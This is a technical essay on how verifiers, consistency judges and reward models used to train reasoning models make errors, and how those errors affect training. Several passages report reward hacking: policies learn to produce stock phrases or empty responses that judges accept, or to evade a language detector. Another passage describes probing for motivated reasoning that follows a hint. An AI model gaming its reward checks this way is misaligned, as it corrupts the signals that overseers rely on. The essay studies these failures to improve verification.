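A probe on the model's hidden states before it had written any reasoning told motivated from aligned responses about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the full text. A probe on the hidden states at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, though only slightly for Llama 3.1 8B. In a harder task, the early probe had to pick out motivated responses from all the others, including those in which the model later resisted the hint. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82.

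Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover which option the hint had favoured. For two of the three models, the probes were more than 86% accurate at the end of the reasoning, and their accuracy remained high even for responses that didn't follow the hint. A verifier that flagged every response with the hint in its hidden states would therefore flag many answers that the hint hadn't changed. In one model and setting, a probe on a middle layer was 99% accurate at the start of the reasoning, close to chance (25%) in the middle and 95% accurate near the end. The model may return to the hint as it prepares to answer.

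The motivated-reasoning probes may also rely on a shortcut. In an aligned response, the model would, by definition, have picked the hinted option without the hint. A probe could therefore separate aligned responses from motivated ones by detecting whether the hint matches the model's own preference, without detecting anything about its later reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes use have any causal role. One test would be to erase those features while the model reasons and check whether it returns to the answer it gives without the hint.

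## Which wrong answers do consistency judges accept?

Because a consistency judge needs no reference answers, a developer might use one in place of a correctness judge. How well that works depends mostly on the model that wrote the answers. Suppose the judge is perfect, accepting a response exactly when its answer follows from the written reasoning. For this judge, "accepted" and "consistent" mean the same thing, so J, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, is

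$$J = P(\text{consistent} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{consistent} \mid \text{wrong})$$

Both probabilities are properties of the generator, so the same judge can be useful with one model and useless with another. Call them $c_R$ and $c_W$, and let $q$ be the share of all answers that are right. Among the accepted answers, the share that are right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{q\,c_R}{q\,c_R + (1-q)\,c_W}$$

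Suppose a generator gets 25% of its answers right, and 95% of those right answers are consistent. If 90% of its wrong answers are also consistent, J is 0.05 and 26% of the accepted answers are right, barely more than the 25% without a judge. If only 50% of the wrong answers are consistent, J rises to 0.45 and 39% of the accepted answers are right, which is a real improvement, although most are still wrong. For 90% of the accepted answers to be right, no more than about 3.5% of the wrong answers could be consistent.

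J can even be negative. This would happen if a model often recalled the right answer and wrote unrelated reasoning for it, as in pen response (d), but reached its wrong answers by reasoning carefully from a misread question, as in (c).

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a language model that judged correctness directly on MATH-500. It accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, for a J of about 0.50. A consistency judge could match that J only if about half of the generator's wrong answers contradicted its own reasoning.

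### Errors that leave the reasoning intact

The instructions for a consistency judge can explicitly require it to accept a wrong answer that matches the reasoning. *SAIL-RL* (2025), a method for training models that work with images and text, tells its judge that a response is consistent if the reasoning claims 1+1=3 and the answer is 3. The judge should fail an answer that contradicts the reasoning, is unrelated to it, or introduces numbers that don't appear in it.

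*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), a framework for auditing reasoning in AI safety evaluations, sorts inconsistencies more finely. In a "reasoning reversal", the reasoning reaches one conclusion and the answer gives another. In "reasoning abandonment", the answer doesn't reflect considerations raised in the reasoning. Other categories cover reasoning that contradicts itself, doesn't build toward a conclusion, or is too thin to have produced the answer. The framework's tasks have no single right answer, so the judge can assess only consistency.

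The 24-pound answer for the pens fits none of these categories, because everything in it follows from the misread price. A consistency judge can catch a slip between two steps, or between the last step and the answer, but checking consistency gives it no grounds to reject an answer based on a misread question or a false fact that the reasoning treats as given.

A stricter check would also cover where the starting assumptions came from. *VeriCoT* (2025) translates each step into a logical formula and uses Z3, a program that tests whether formulas can all be true together. The method records an error if a step contradicts what it has already established, and moves on if the step follows from it. Otherwise, it looks for a premise in the source text that would support the step. The claim that each pen costs 2 pounds has no such support in the question, so this method could catch the misreading.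 But checking that the source supports a premise is optional, and a language model does it. If that model also misreads the price, the rest of the calculation will pass Z3's check.

### Stronger models make more coherent mistakes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied how verification changes as generators improve. They had 15 models, from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma to GPT-4o, solve problems and judge, without a reference answer, whether one another's solutions were correct. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. J cannot exceed the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejects, so it was at most 0.17 for Qwen3-32B's solutions.

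The same trend appeared with nearly all the verifiers, and on knowledge questions and logical reasoning. Problem difficulty doesn't explain it, because the comparison used only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once. The verifiers already accepted right answers at a high rate, which rose only slightly with stronger generators.

One problem from the paper suggests that a judge can catch a wrong answer that contradicts its own reasoning but miss one that follows from a false premise. The problem asks for the probability that two people, each picking a number at random from the first six primes, get an even sum. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the probability is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then included the case with an odd sum and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B noticed the contradiction,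 worked out 13/18 and rejected the solution. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2, and calculated 25/36 without any further mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution and repeated GPT-4o's false claim that both numbers must be odd, even though it had solved the same problem correctly when judging Llama's attempt.

To see whether this was typical, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to search 98,782 wrong solutions for surface errors (self-contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers). These errors became rarer as generators got stronger. The trend combines all three kinds, so it doesn't show how much self-contradiction alone fell. It also covers only wrong solutions, but calculating J for a consistency judge would require the same check on correct ones.

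Mistakes in the answer keys probably exaggerate the drop from 68% to 17%. If a key is wrong, a correct solution counts as an error, and a verifier that accepts it appears to be wrong. Problems with wrong keys are likely to enter the comparison because even the best generators appear to fail them. They also make up a larger share of a strong generator's apparent errors, because it makes fewer real ones. Zhou and colleagues used several programs and models to check whether answers matched the key, but those checks don't correct mistakes in the key.

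The trend persisted with more thorough verifiers, both when the verifier had to solve the problem before judging the solution and when Zhou and colleagues used reasoning models that wrote long checks. Solving the problem first can also cause errors on hard questions, because a verifier that gets the wrong answer may reject a right one for not matching. According to Gupta and Joshi, the verifier in one of these experiments rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest quarter. In the hardest quarter, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections.

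When a question has few answer options, a verifier that settles on a wrong answer can do worse than guessing. If there are three options and the verifier always picks the same wrong one, it rejects every right answer. It also accepts half of the wrong answers if the generator's errors are split evenly between the two wrong options, so J is −0.5. Zhou and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why some verifiers did worse than chance on hard logic questions.

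As a result, verification helps weaker generators more. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B started 10.3 points behind Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap was 2.5 points. For strong generators, filtering raised accuracy by at most about 10 points, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did nearly as well as GPT-4o as a verifier because neither could find many of the errors.

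Sampling more answers may not expose these errors either. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors where a model gives the same wrong answer every time. As models got larger, these errors stayed about as common or became more common, while other errors became much less common. All four types of detector in the study detected the repeated errors poorly. *FACT-E* would probably do poorly too, because its consistency score averages a model's repeated judgments of whether a chain is enough to reach the correct answer. If the model misreads the question every time, the average will be high.

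A different model can help, since models often repeat different mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* improved detection by adding a second model's hidden states to the probe's input. But a large panel of judges may help less than expected. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the mistakes of nine leading models overlapped so much that the models counted as only about two independent votes.

### Do reward models need the question?

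The verifiers in *Variation in Verification* were general language models that wrote out their verdicts. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that reward models also give coherent reasoning too much credit, even when they are trained on correctness labels. They tested four open models that score mathematical solutions: two from the Skywork series, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two based on Llama 3.1 8B. One of the Llama models is an outcome reward model, which scores the whole solution. The other three models are process reward models, which score every step, and the team used their scores for the last step.

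The team changed the input in six ways and compared the new score with the original:

- removing the question
- removing the first half of the steps
- removing the second half of the steps
- removing all the steps and leaving only the final answer
- pairing the solution with a different question
- replacing the numbers in the question with random ones

Removing the question generally changed the smaller Skywork model's scores least. Removing all the steps changed them more than any other deletion, and random numbers had the largest effect of the changes to the question, especially on GSM8K. Xu and colleagues also ranked 4 to 32 solutions to each problem before and after some of these changes. Removing the question preserved the original ranking best, while removing the first half of the steps or swapping in another question disrupted it more. They conclude that reward models mainly assess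 whether a solution is coherent, and that understanding the question matters less than researchers had assumed.

The result with random numbers seems to support the opposite conclusion. The solution was unchanged, and so just as coherent as before, but it no longer answered the question. A judge that looked only at the solution would give it the same score, while a judge of correctness, or of whether the solution fits the question, should change its score.

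Removing the question might have little effect even on a good judge, because solutions often restate it. A solution that begins "12 pens make 4 groups of 3, and each group costs 2 pounds" contains nearly everything a reader needs to check the total. A missing question also gives the judge no evidence that the solution is wrong.

The best-of-N results are a better test, because they show whether the changes affect which answer the reward model picks. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. The Skywork models chose among 16 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the Llama models chose among 8 solutions by a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama. (The averages come from the individual benchmark scores, since two of the published averages for the larger Skywork model don't match them.)

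| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B (%) | Skywork 7B (%) | Llama, outcome (%) | Llama, process (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model, one solution | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of steps removed | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of steps removed | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
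| Different question | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Removing the question reduced the gain from the Skywork models by only 0.2 to 0.4 points. But the full gain was only 2 to 3 points, so no change to the input could have reduced it much. On MATH-500, the smaller model did better without the question, by three problems out of 500.

The results are clearer for the Llama models because they added 8 to 10 points. Removing the question reduced the outcome model's gain by 3 points, or nearly 30%, about as much as removing half the steps did. It reduced the process model's gain by about a quarter. When given the wrong question, both models did worse than random selection, so they do use the question when they have it.

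The table therefore shows that a reward model can judge solutions largely from their text alone, but not that it ignores the question when it has one. It also doesn't show how well these models catch misreadings, the errors for which the question matters most. Without the question, a model can't distinguish the 24-pound answer from a correct solution to a problem in which pens cost 2 pounds each. The small loss could mean that few of the solutions contained a misreading, or that the reward models missed the misreadings even with the question. A direct test would pair a correct solution with an equally tidy one based on a misreading and check which scores higher.

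Reward models also differ in how much they penalize a solution that doesn't match its question. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) paired solutions with unrelated questions and scored them with two process reward models. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork model typically lowered its score by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is the same size, hardly changed its score, so a well-written solution to the wrong problem would still score high.

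Tiwari and colleagues then inserted false assumptions into the reasoning and left the question unchanged. The Qwen model's score often fell by the full point, though many of the corrupted solutions still scored high. Skywork's scores fell less overall. Rephrasing a solution or changing its length moved most scores by less than 0.1 for both models. Each model seems to check part of what makes a solution correct and to miss errors in the other part. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that process reward models mainly detect fluent reasoning, but fluency alone wouldn't explain why Skywork reacted to an unrelated question or why Qwen's score often fell by a full point for a false assumption.

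### Correcting high scores for flawed steps

Some high-scoring errors are self-contradictory. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows a solution in which one step requires 5 ≤ x ≤ −5. No number satisfies this, but the process reward model scored the step 0.973, and the final answer was wrong. A good consistency judge would have rejected that step.

Song and colleagues attribute such scores to features of the text that have nothing to do with correctness, such as length or stock phrases. If annotators tended to give higher marks to steps with a certain style, the reward model will have learned to reward that style. In the language of causal inference, the style is a confounder, because it influences both the reasoning and the score. The standard remedy, called backdoor adjustment, is to work out the score $s(x, z)$ that the same reasoning $x$ would get at each value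 $z$ of the confounder, and to average those scores using $p(z)$, the overall share of steps with that value:

$$s_{\text{adjusted}}(x) = \sum_z p(z)\,s(x, z)$$

Suppose a stylistic feature appears in 20% of steps, and a flawed step scores 0.97 with the feature and 0.60 without it. The adjusted score is 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.60, or about 0.67, whether or not the step has the feature.

To find the features, the team trained sparse autoencoders on the reward model's hidden states from about 190,000 reasoning steps. They labelled steps that were wrong but had high scores, and looked for features whose activity differed sharply between those steps and all the others. For each new step, they set those features to a range of typical values, recomputed the score each time and took a weighted average of the scores.

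The adjusted scores guided a search that built solutions one step at a time and kept the most promising partial solutions. Accuracy, averaged over three generators and two reward models, rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. The adjustment lowered the scores of the flawed steps by only about 0.04 on average, so a step at 0.973 would typically still score above 0.9. The gains presumably come from choices between steps with similar scores, where a small change can put the better step ahead.

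It is less clear whether the method removes a stylistic bias. The team chose features that were unusually active or inactive in wrong steps with high scores. These features may carry real information about errors, so the improvement could come from the new error labels rather than the causal correction. Adjusting randomly chosen features had almost no effect, which shows that the choice of features matters but not why. A stricter comparison would train a reward model on the same labelled steps. Even a perfect correction for style would not affect the 24-pound answer, because its wording need not be unusual.

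### Evidence that consistency tracks correctness

The results for weak generators show that consistency can be informative, because these models' errors often contradict their own reasoning. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) provides a different kind of evidence by testing Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which had not been trained for consistency. The model compares two responses to a prompt that may include images. It describes the images, lists the claims in each response, checks them against its descriptions and then scores both responses. This format alone raised accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. Each task had only 500 examples, so the 1.7-point gain on visual reasoning could easily be chance.

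Kumar and colleagues use "consistency" differently in this paper. They swap the two responses, along with the model's notes on them, and have the model finish its evaluation again. The judgment is consistent if the model still prefers the same response.

Kumar and colleagues tested the model with the real images, with images from other examples, and with blank grey squares. Consistency and accuracy were both highest with the real images. Consistency was lowest with images from other examples, and accuracy fell close to chance in both altered conditions. Kumar and colleagues take the drop in both measures as evidence that consistency reflects whether the model's reasoning matches what is in the images.

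But these are averages over three conditions, and J depends on individual answers. The averages don't show whether the model's right judgments are more consistent than its wrong ones when it sees the real image. The blank squares also complicate the pattern, because they gave higher consistency than the wrong images even though accuracy was near chance with both. Kumar and colleagues suggest that without an image, the model invents observations that may happen to agree with the responses. They acknowledge that a model could produce "consistency theater", reasoning that is coherent and survives the swap but ignores the images. A judge that always preferred the longer response would pass the swap test every time.

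*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) measures how often right and wrong answers reappear when a chain of thought is cut off partway through and the model writes a new ending. It finds that the probability of reappearing is higher for right answers ($r_C$) than for wrong ones ($r_W$). For a judge that accepts an answer whenever it reappears, J equals $r_C - r_W$.

This judge has an advantage over one that only reads the text, because the model may avoid its mistake when it writes a new ending. How much that helps depends on where the cut is. If the model misread the price of the pens in its first sentence and the cut comes later, the new ending builds on the same misreading and will probably reach 24 again.

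## How much verifier error can training withstand?

A verifier that makes mistakes can still train a better policy, because GRPO uses only the differences between the rewards in a group. Suppose the mistakes depend on nothing except whether the answer is right. The verifier accepts any wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects any right one with probability $\rho^-$, whatever the question or the wording. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward the verifier gives. Then

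$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Gupta and Joshi base their survey on this equation. The first term is the same for every response, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. This leaves the true reward multiplied by J.

Gupta and Joshi report that Cai, Wang and Liu (2025) measured two verifiers on MATH-500 in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. Right answers receive an average reward of 0.896 and wrong ones receive 0, so J is 0.896. The other verifier, the language-model judge from the previous section, gives right answers an average reward of 0.838 and wrong ones 0.336, so J is 0.502.

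GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which complicates the picture. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong answers by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards on that question. For the two MATH-500 verifiers, this formula gives the following gaps:

| Share of the policy's answers that are right | Perfect verifier | Rule checker | Language model |
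|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 3.14 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.02 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 2.27 | 1.23 |

On hard questions, where right answers are rare, the language model provides only 31% of the signal a perfect verifier would, far less than we would expect from its J. The rule checker provides 94% on these questions, but only 68% once the policy is nearly always right. False positives therefore do the most harm early in training, and false negatives late in training.

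This may explain one of Rad and colleagues' results on programming tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that, with J fixed at 0.3, training reached a score of 16.0 when most verifier errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise. A policy that scores this low is wrong most of the time, which is when false positives do more harm.

### Can longer training make up for random errors?

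Rad and colleagues turn the advantage gap into an equation for $p$, the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. If J is positive, $p$ falls towards zero, and if J is negative, it rises towards one. If J is zero, the rewards carry no information and $p$ stays the same on average. The size of J affects how fast $p$ moves but not which value it approaches, which the paper summarises as "rate, not fate". The result assumes that the policy sometimes gets the question right, since training cannot reinforce an answer that never appears.

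They estimate that a verifier with a J of 0.5 needs about twice as many training steps as a perfect one. That is reasonable for modest targets but too optimistic for high ones. In a numerical solution of the equation, training with the language-model verifier takes about 2.2 times as long as with a perfect verifier to go from 50% to 90% right, and about 4.2 times as long to go from 50% to 99%. The figures for the rule checker are 1.3 and 2.1. The slowdown grows because false negatives keep penalising some right answers even when almost every answer is right. With a fixed training budget, this delay looks the same as a permanent loss of accuracy.

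In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, Rad and colleagues found the predicted switch from improvement to decline as J crossed zero. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports a less encouraging result from training two smaller Qwen models on GSM8K with artificial verifier errors. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of the answer supplies the reward.) The resulting gap in accuracy persisted despite much more compute, but the extra compute went into sampling more responses per question. More samples make each update less erratic without changing its average size, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether more training steps would close the gap.

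Many training set-ups also use a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving too far from its starting point. Gupta and Joshi note that, with this penalty, accuracy in Rad and colleagues' equations settles at a level that depends on J, so even unlimited training wouldn't remove the loss in accuracy. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, which used a KL penalty and a fixed budget, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. The runs also omitted ratio clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

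### Large amounts of noise, small losses

The best-known evidence that training can tolerate verifier error comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the reward of every response to a random 40% of them. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. When they reversed the rewards for 50% of the problems, where J is zero, training failed.

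In another experiment in the same paper, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, regardless of its answer. Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then fell as responses grew so long that they were cut off before the final answer. The model could therefore make most of the improvement from 5% to 75.9% without any information about correctness. Only the last roughly 6 points seem to have depended on that information, and the run with 40% of questions flipped gained about a third of them. The exact fraction means little because these are peak scores, but the noisy rewards probably taught the model less than the headline figure suggests.

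Tolerance also depends on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to weaker reasoning ability, since the model also did poorly without noise. Results from Qwen models call for caution too. In experiments Gupta and Joshi describe, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards, while Llama models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen saw the benchmark in its training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey use a Qwen model.

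It also matters whether errors affect all of a question's responses or only some of them. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for every response to a question because they expected flipping individual responses to do little beyond slowing training. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on code that found the opposite. Flipping all the rewards on up to 15% of questions kept the best result within 2 points of a clean run, while flipping 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

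Trained reward models don't make purely random errors, so Lv and colleagues also tested three of them on open-ended questions. The models were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate at telling more helpful responses from less helpful ones. If both kinds are equally common, these accuracies correspond to J values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. GPT-4o compared the resulting policies on 200 questions. The policy trained with the most accurate reward model had a net advantage of only 4 percentage points over the second but 25 over the third. The least accurate reward model also gave scores that clustered around the middle of the scale, so low accuracy may not be the only reason for its policy's weak result.

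### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

A wrong reference answer causes the same error every time the question comes up. Suppose the answer key for the pen problem says 24. A checker that works perfectly will reject every correct response of 8 and accept every response of 24. If half the policy's wrong answers are 24, J for this question is −0.5. A developer who measured J across the whole dataset could miss this. If 30% of the questions were like this one and the rest had correct keys, the average J would be 0.55, but training would still push the policy towards the wrong answer on that 30%.

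Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested labels of this kind by replacing correct reference answers with wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced. Earlier work with the same labels had reported little harm, but Zhu and Kang checked them with GPT-5 Pro and by hand and found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong labels were right. After they removed these, training with 10% wrong labels gave an average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks 1.5 points lower than training with clean labels, and training with 100% wrong labels gave one 9.8 points lower.

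Even the model trained entirely on wrong labels did better than the original model when each had one attempt, probably because it had learned to format its answers correctly. Training with a reward for answer format alone worked about as well. With several attempts at each problem, the model trained on wrong labels solved fewer problems than the original. Its reward was also 149% higher than that of the model trained on correct labels, since it could earn reward mostly by repeating answers it already tended to give. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop".

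*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* states that a label affects training only if the policy can produce a response that matches it. If the answer key gives 731 and no response ever matches it, every reward is zero and the group provides no signal. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, random labels pushed accuracy 7 to 28 points below the original model's, although by this reasoning they should be fairly harmless. A possible explanation is that GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes. In Zhu and Kang's groups of 16, a single chance match with a random label gets an advantage of about +3.9.

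Errors by human annotators cause similar damage. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Five models were 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

### False positives that the policy can learn to produce

Verifier errors do the most harm when the policy can cause them by changing how it writes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors by adding known flaws to a perfect verifier for sums of decimal numbers. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for 500 steps, and with the perfect verifier both models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Because the true answers were always available, they could compare the reward the policy received with the reward it deserved.

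| Flaw in the verifier | What the policy learned | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in a common format | To avoid the format | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in English | To write in Chinese (Qwen) or to confuse the language detector (OLMo) | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | To approximate | Plateau |
| Accepts answers close to the right one, but only on one side | To overestimate or underestimate | Worse than the two-sided version |
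| Accepts anything containing a certain word | To write in a style that includes the word | Plateau or collapse, depending on the word |

The false negatives did limited harm because the policy could learn to avoid them and then receive accurate rewards. Under the rule against English, the policy recovered even though the verifier initially rejected nearly every right answer. But the policy needs a way to avoid the error, and it could learn nothing in a subject where the verifier rejected every answer. *TinyV* (2025) gives an ordinary example of a false negative, in which two rule-based checkers reject an answer mathematically equivalent to the reference. Gupta and Joshi report that training reached 51.8% with such errors and 54.5% after a small model had repaired them.

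When a verifier has false positives, the easiest way for a model to earn more reward is to learn to produce the errors the verifier accepts. The verifier that tolerated approximate answers accepted almost everything by about step 50, and after that its rewards no longer distinguished good responses from bad ones. The one-sided version covered half the range, so it began with fewer false positives, but it gave a worse result.

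The choice of word made an even larger difference. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy plateaued at 64.3% with one word and collapsed to 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% with the perfect verifier. The policy adopted both the word and the style of writing in which it normally appears, and for the second word that style ended in made-up numbers.

To predict which way training would go, Egashira and colleagues define a feature's conditional advantage as the average true advantage of the responses that contain it:

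$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses with feature $t$, and $A^*$ is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give. The value is positive if responses with the feature are right more often than other responses. In tests with many short phrases, common phrases with a negative value led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive value led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a positive value tended to spread along with the right answers, while rare phrases with a negative value faded before doing harm.

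Measuring J before training reveals none of this. Suppose 5% of wrong answers use a certain style, and the verifier always accepts that style but makes no other mistakes. J starts at 0.95. If the policy is right 20% of the time when it writes normally, answers in that style earn five times as much reward on average as normal ones, so training makes the style more common. Once every response uses it, the verifier accepts everything and J is zero.

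Real verifiers have flaws of this sort. In one case Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy trained against a language-model judge ended up producing the same stock phrase, with no solution, in 94% of its outputs. Against another judge, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on mathematics, usually because the policy learned to give empty responses, which the judge accepted. Systematic false positives do not always have this effect. When incomplete software tests passed some faulty programs, the reward during training rose by 8.4 points more than it should have, but accuracy on new problems was unaffected. The policy apparently never learned a general way to write faulty programs that passed those tests.

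Egashira and colleagues found that when they used a perfect verifier on every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it on every second step. In most cases, the policy kept the rewarded feature and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Where does a consistent but wrong answer belong?

Egashira and colleagues did not test a verifier that rewards consistency, so this is an inference from their results. A judge that accepts the 24-pound answer does so because of a property of the response and will accept it every time, so the error is systematic. It also looks learnable, since a policy can make any answer consistent by stating whatever its reasoning concluded.

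The conditional advantage of consistency then depends on the generator. If the policy gets a share $q$ of its answers right on every question, and a share $a$ of its consistent answers are right, the value is

$$C = \frac{a - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

$C$ has the same sign as J. The earlier generator gets 25% of its answers right, and 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones are consistent, so $a$ is 26% and $C$ is 0.02. If only half of its wrong answers were consistent, $C$ would rise to 0.32. $C$ reaches its maximum of 1.73 for a feature that all the right answers have and none of the wrong ones do.

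A small positive value suggests that accuracy will plateau. It might improve while the policy still contradicts itself, but once nearly every response is consistent, the rewards are equal and training stops, whether or not the answers are right. A negative value would suggest that accuracy will decline, because a consistency reward would then discourage right answers more than wrong ones.

A verifier trained to judge correctness can also accept the 24-pound answer if it misreads the price in the same way the policy did. This case seems closer to Zhu and Kang's wrong labels, because the error is limited to particular questions and rewards a mistake the policy already tends to make. I expect accuracy to fall gradually in this case, unless the policy finds a type of misreading that the verifier accepts on many questions, such as replacing a hard problem with an easier one.

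### Correcting the rewards

If errors depend only on whether the answer is right, a developer who knows the error rates can adjust for them. Cai, Wang and Liu propose two methods. The backward correction inverts the noise equation:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{J}$$

For the language-model verifier on MATH-500, an accepted response gets a corrected reward of 1.32 and a rejected one gets −0.67. Over many responses, right answers average exactly 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. But the individual rewards are more spread out, and the spread grows as J gets smaller. The correction has to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it, because subtracting a constant from every reward and dividing by another doesn't change the standardised scores. Egashira and colleagues consider the correction at that point little more than a change in learning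 rate.

The forward correction reweights each response's contribution to the update and needs only the false-negative rate, $\rho^-$. One workable choice is to weight accepted responses by $\rho^-$ and rejected ones by $-(1-\rho^-)$, which gives 0.162 and −0.838 for the same verifier. The weights then average zero for right answers and −0.502 for wrong ones, so the update points in the correct direction on average. To estimate the rate during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck some of the answers the rule checker rejected. They found that the forward version learned faster and remained stable under heavier noise.

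Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers over an uncorrected rule-based reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO*, which estimates error rates from labelled examples, gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics with trained reward models.

Neither method helps when the errors are tied to particular questions. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rate for a dataset with 50% wrong labels, and it did no better than ordinary GRPO. None of the five modified algorithms they tried consistently did better, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training. Both corrections adjust every accepted response in the same way, and likewise every rejected one. In the pen problem with the wrong key, the answer 24 therefore still scores above the answer 8, and training still favours it. A correction would have to reverse the order on this question and leave it alone on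 others, which requires knowing which keys are wrong.

Learnable false positives are a different problem because the error rate changes as the policy discovers them. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against such errors.

### Why accuracy before training guarantees so little

Learning theory can say precisely what a good score on a test set promises. In Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a verifier reads a solution step by step and must identify the first faulty step, if there is one. The learner picks a verifier from a family $H$ of candidates, one of which is perfect, using solutions that come with the first error marked. If it picks any candidate that makes no mistakes on

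$$m = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\log|H| + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

random solutions, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ that candidate will be wrong on at most a share $\epsilon$ of new solutions. With a million candidates, about 340 labelled solutions are enough for 95% accuracy with 95% confidence.

The guarantee covers only new solutions from the same source as the labelled ones. Balcan and colleagues point out that using the verifier can change that source. If it rejects a step, the model may try replacements until one passes. If every attempt is wrong and each has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes is 63%. Reinforcement learning changes the source further, since each update makes the model more likely to repeat whatever passed.

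Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal. On most questions, a "trustable" verifier must reject every faulty solution, including kinds that never appeared in training. The number of training questions needed depends on how many correct solutions each question has. If there are only a few and the learner sees them all, the number is the same as in the formula above. Any step that departs from the known solutions counts as faulty, so the learner can construct its own negative examples. However, the verifier will also reject a valid argument that isn't among the known solutions.

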